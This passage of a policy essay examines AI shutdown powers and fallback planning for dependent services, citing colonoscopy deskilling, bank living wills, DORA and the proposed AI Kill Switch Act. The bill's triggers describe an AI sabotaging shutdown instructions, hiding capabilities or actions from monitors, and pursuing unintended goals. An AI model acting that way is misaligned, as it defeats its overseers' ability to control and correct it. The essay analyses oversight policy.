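where *α* is again the rate of learning and *β* is now the rate of forgetting. (If the result is negative, capability falls almost to zero.) With the rates that Park and colleagues used for colonoscopy, doctors who do a fifth of their work unaided keep 92 per cent of their capability. With the rates in their simulations, the same practice preserves less than 1 per cent, and even doing half the work unaided preserves only about 41 per cent.

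The Polish colonoscopy study casts doubt on the more hopeful figure. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it. With the colonoscopy rates, the model predicts that they would lose only about 2 per cent of their capability, but their unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth. Either something other than the AI caused most of that fall, or part-time practice protects people much less than the model implies.

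In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots practice flying by hand when conditions allow, after its analysis of flight data found an increase in manual flying errors.

Practice maintains individual skills, but it doesn't show whether a whole hospital can manage without its model. The hospital could test this with drills, turning the model off in one ward for a shift, then everywhere for a day, and eventually for a week. The longer drills matter because staff can get through a short one by putting work off, as the heavy users in South Korea did for four days. Managers should record delays and mistakes as well as whether the ward stayed open.

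Shutdown drills can harm patients, so a hospital would have to start with extra staff on duty and agree in advance when to turn the model back on. The extra staff would make the drills go better than a real shutdown.

The case for shutdown drills rests mostly on experience with other equipment. American hospitals run their emergency generators every month because a generator left idle may not start. Netflix wrote software that switches off its servers during working hours, so that its engineers have to build services that keep running when servers fail. Doctors will probably need longer rehearsals for losing an AI model, because they have to work differently without it, whereas a generator supplies the same electricity as the grid.

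RAND's 2025 report on emergency preparedness for AI loss of control is about incidents in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI. It covers how to detect such incidents, alert the right people and contain the AI. Those plans are necessary, but a hospital that relies on the AI may only start to have difficulties once the AI has been contained and switched off.

### Living wills for banks

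Large banks already have to plan for their own failure. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress required them to write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. A plan has to identify the operations that others depend on, such as processing payments, and show how those operations would continue.

Regulators can reject a bank's plan and restrict the bank until the plan improves. In April 2016 they found the plans of five large American banks not credible. Wells Fargo's second attempt was still inadequate, so in December they barred the bank from setting up new international banking units or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries. Regulators could treat AI developers similarly, for example by stopping a developer from signing up more hospitals until those it already serves have a working fallback. That would make the developer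 pay for some of the preparation it might otherwise leave to others.

The failure of Credit Suisse in March 2023 shows how such a plan can go unused. Switzerland had required its largest banks to prepare for an orderly failure, and the authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse. But when customers withdrew their money, they arranged over a weekend for UBS to buy the bank for 3 billion francs, with a government guarantee against some of the losses. No country had ever wound up a bank of that global importance. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that using the plan would have been legal but would have done considerable economic damage, and that it was no time for experiments.

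The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, concluded later that year that resolution had been a workable alternative. If so, the plan was still useful because it gave the authorities a fallback in case the sale fell through. If Keller-Sutter was right, years of planning had given Switzerland a legal power that was too harmful to use. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody had tried the plan. A government can't rehearse the failure of a whole bank, but it can test an AI shutdown on a small scale, for example by turning off the system in one hospital for a week.

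The rescue also depended on a second large Swiss bank that could take over the first. Switzerland now has only one bank of that size, UBS, and could not rescue it the same way. Withdrawing a dangerous AI model could create a similar problem if all its customers moved to the same rival.

### Exit strategies for technology suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is a closer precedent because it covers dependence on technology. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must be able to stop using the service without disrupting their business or harming service to customers. They must also identify alternatives, plan how to move their data and work, and test the plan.

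The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) also requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. If a regulator learned that a fraud-screening model was unsafe, the register could help it find which banks used the model and for what. DORA does not cover hospitals or hauliers, so in the country with the unsafe model, only the banks would have to prepare in this way.

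DORA protects the people who depend on a service better than any of the proposals for AI shutdown do, but it works best when customers have time to leave a supplier. Contracts for critical services must include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service. That period would not help if a government ordered the supplier to stop immediately. Several banks may also have named the same alternative supplier, which might not have room for all of them at once, and no single bank's test would reveal that.

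### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the main American bill on AI shutdown on 23 July 2026. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that at least one of these had happened outside structured testing:

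- The AI sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

The order must be proportionate and can range from suspending particular users to shutting down the whole system. Defying it could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request counts as refused. The order stays in force throughout. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

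The bill offers much less to the people who rely on the system. The company would have to tell users about the order as far as practicable, but only after the Secretary had issued it. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider whether to require developers to be able to move dependent work to a backup or an earlier version, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but need not act on either. A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for lacking a working off switch, but it could be fined for leaving customers without a fallback only if the Secretary chose to write a rule requiring one. The bill gives only the company a right of appeal, so a hospital that expected patients to die could not use that process. The bill also sets no end date for an order and no criteria for restarting the AI.

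Changing "consider" to "require" for the backup would fix part of this, because developers would then have to maintain backups as well as off switches. Hospitals would still need to test the backups on their own wards.

The sponsors of a bill to require kill switches say it addresses two recent incidents, the breach at Hugging Face and the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It is doubtful that the bill would have covered either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so on a literal reading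 it had earned nothing in that year, although the Secretary could change the definitions.

The bill has not become law and was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take over in January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. He will then be fourth in the House Democratic leadership, which should help. But *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports little movement on federal standards. In September the Senate blocked another bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to include a way for people to shut their systems down.

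### Would a kill switch law make things worse?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that it remains unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act does name an official, the Secretary, but it is vaguer about what justifies an order. The Secretary would have wide discretion over an AI that pursues an unintended goal, even if it harms nobody, but might have no power over a model that leaks confidential records if the leaks were accidental and had caused less than $100 million of damage.

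The current legal position is hardly clearer. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the June order against Anthropic a "standardless export letter". Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. If the bill were rejected, officials could therefore still shut down AI systems under laws written for other purposes, which might not mention the people who depend on the systems either.

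Other critics think the switch itself is dangerous. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that it would create new risks for critical infrastructure, and that regulators should concentrate on testing, secure design and resilience. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to a 1990s plan to give the US government a way into encrypted phone calls. An attacker who gained control of a switch could cause the kind of sudden shutdown that a government would hesitate to order. But resilience would also make a switch safer to use, because a hospital with a tested fallback would suffer less from a shutdown by either an attacker or the government. The critics' argument is therefore a good reason to require fallbacks in the same law.

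Giella reports a different objection from Bill Gates, who thinks AI cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and would prefer compulsory monitoring. He may be right about what most current systems can do, but a government might need to stop the record-leaking model even though it has never resisted anything.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) advises officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will end an incident, because broader shutdowns may cause more collateral damage. Officials would need to know who controls that measure and how to reach them. They would also need to know who depends on the system, but the AI Kill Switch Act does not require anyone to keep a register like the one under DORA.

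Officials with the authority to order a shutdown may still be unable to carry it out quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, examines whether American officials could stop an out-of-control AI by cutting off its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so swiftly within the law, and that if companies would not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. It also argues that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Cutting power would also be poorly suited to protecting dependent services, since it could stop harmless systems in the same building.

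### California, Britain and the European Union

Most other proposals also focus on ordering the shutdown. On 18 November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), they would also require independent safety testing and plans for containing risks. Those measures could make an emergency less likely, but they would not give a hospital another way to write its notes if its AI system were shut down.

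In Britain, a member of parliament has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government shut down an AI system or the data centre running it. According to NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, the government would need reasonable grounds to believe that the technology was compromised and likely to cause harm such as large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure. A shutdown can also cause such disruption, so ministers would need estimates of the harm from shutting the technology down and from leaving it running.

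The European Union's AI Act already contains duties to stop AI systems, although those for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it in a safe state. A provider that finds its system breaks the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Under the Act, withdrawal stops the supply to new users, while a recall takes the system away from existing ones. A regulator could therefore use withdrawal to stop dependence from growing, much like the workload freeze in a staged decommissioning. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

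The AI Act does not require backup plans for the people who depend on a high-risk system. It mentions such plans only as one way a provider may make the system robust. Other EU rules cover some of this gap. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires most sizeable hospitals to have business-continuity plans, which could include working without an AI model. Ordinary haulage firms are mostly outside NIS2, so an AI freight scheduler could be recalled while the hauliers using it had no legal duty to prepare.
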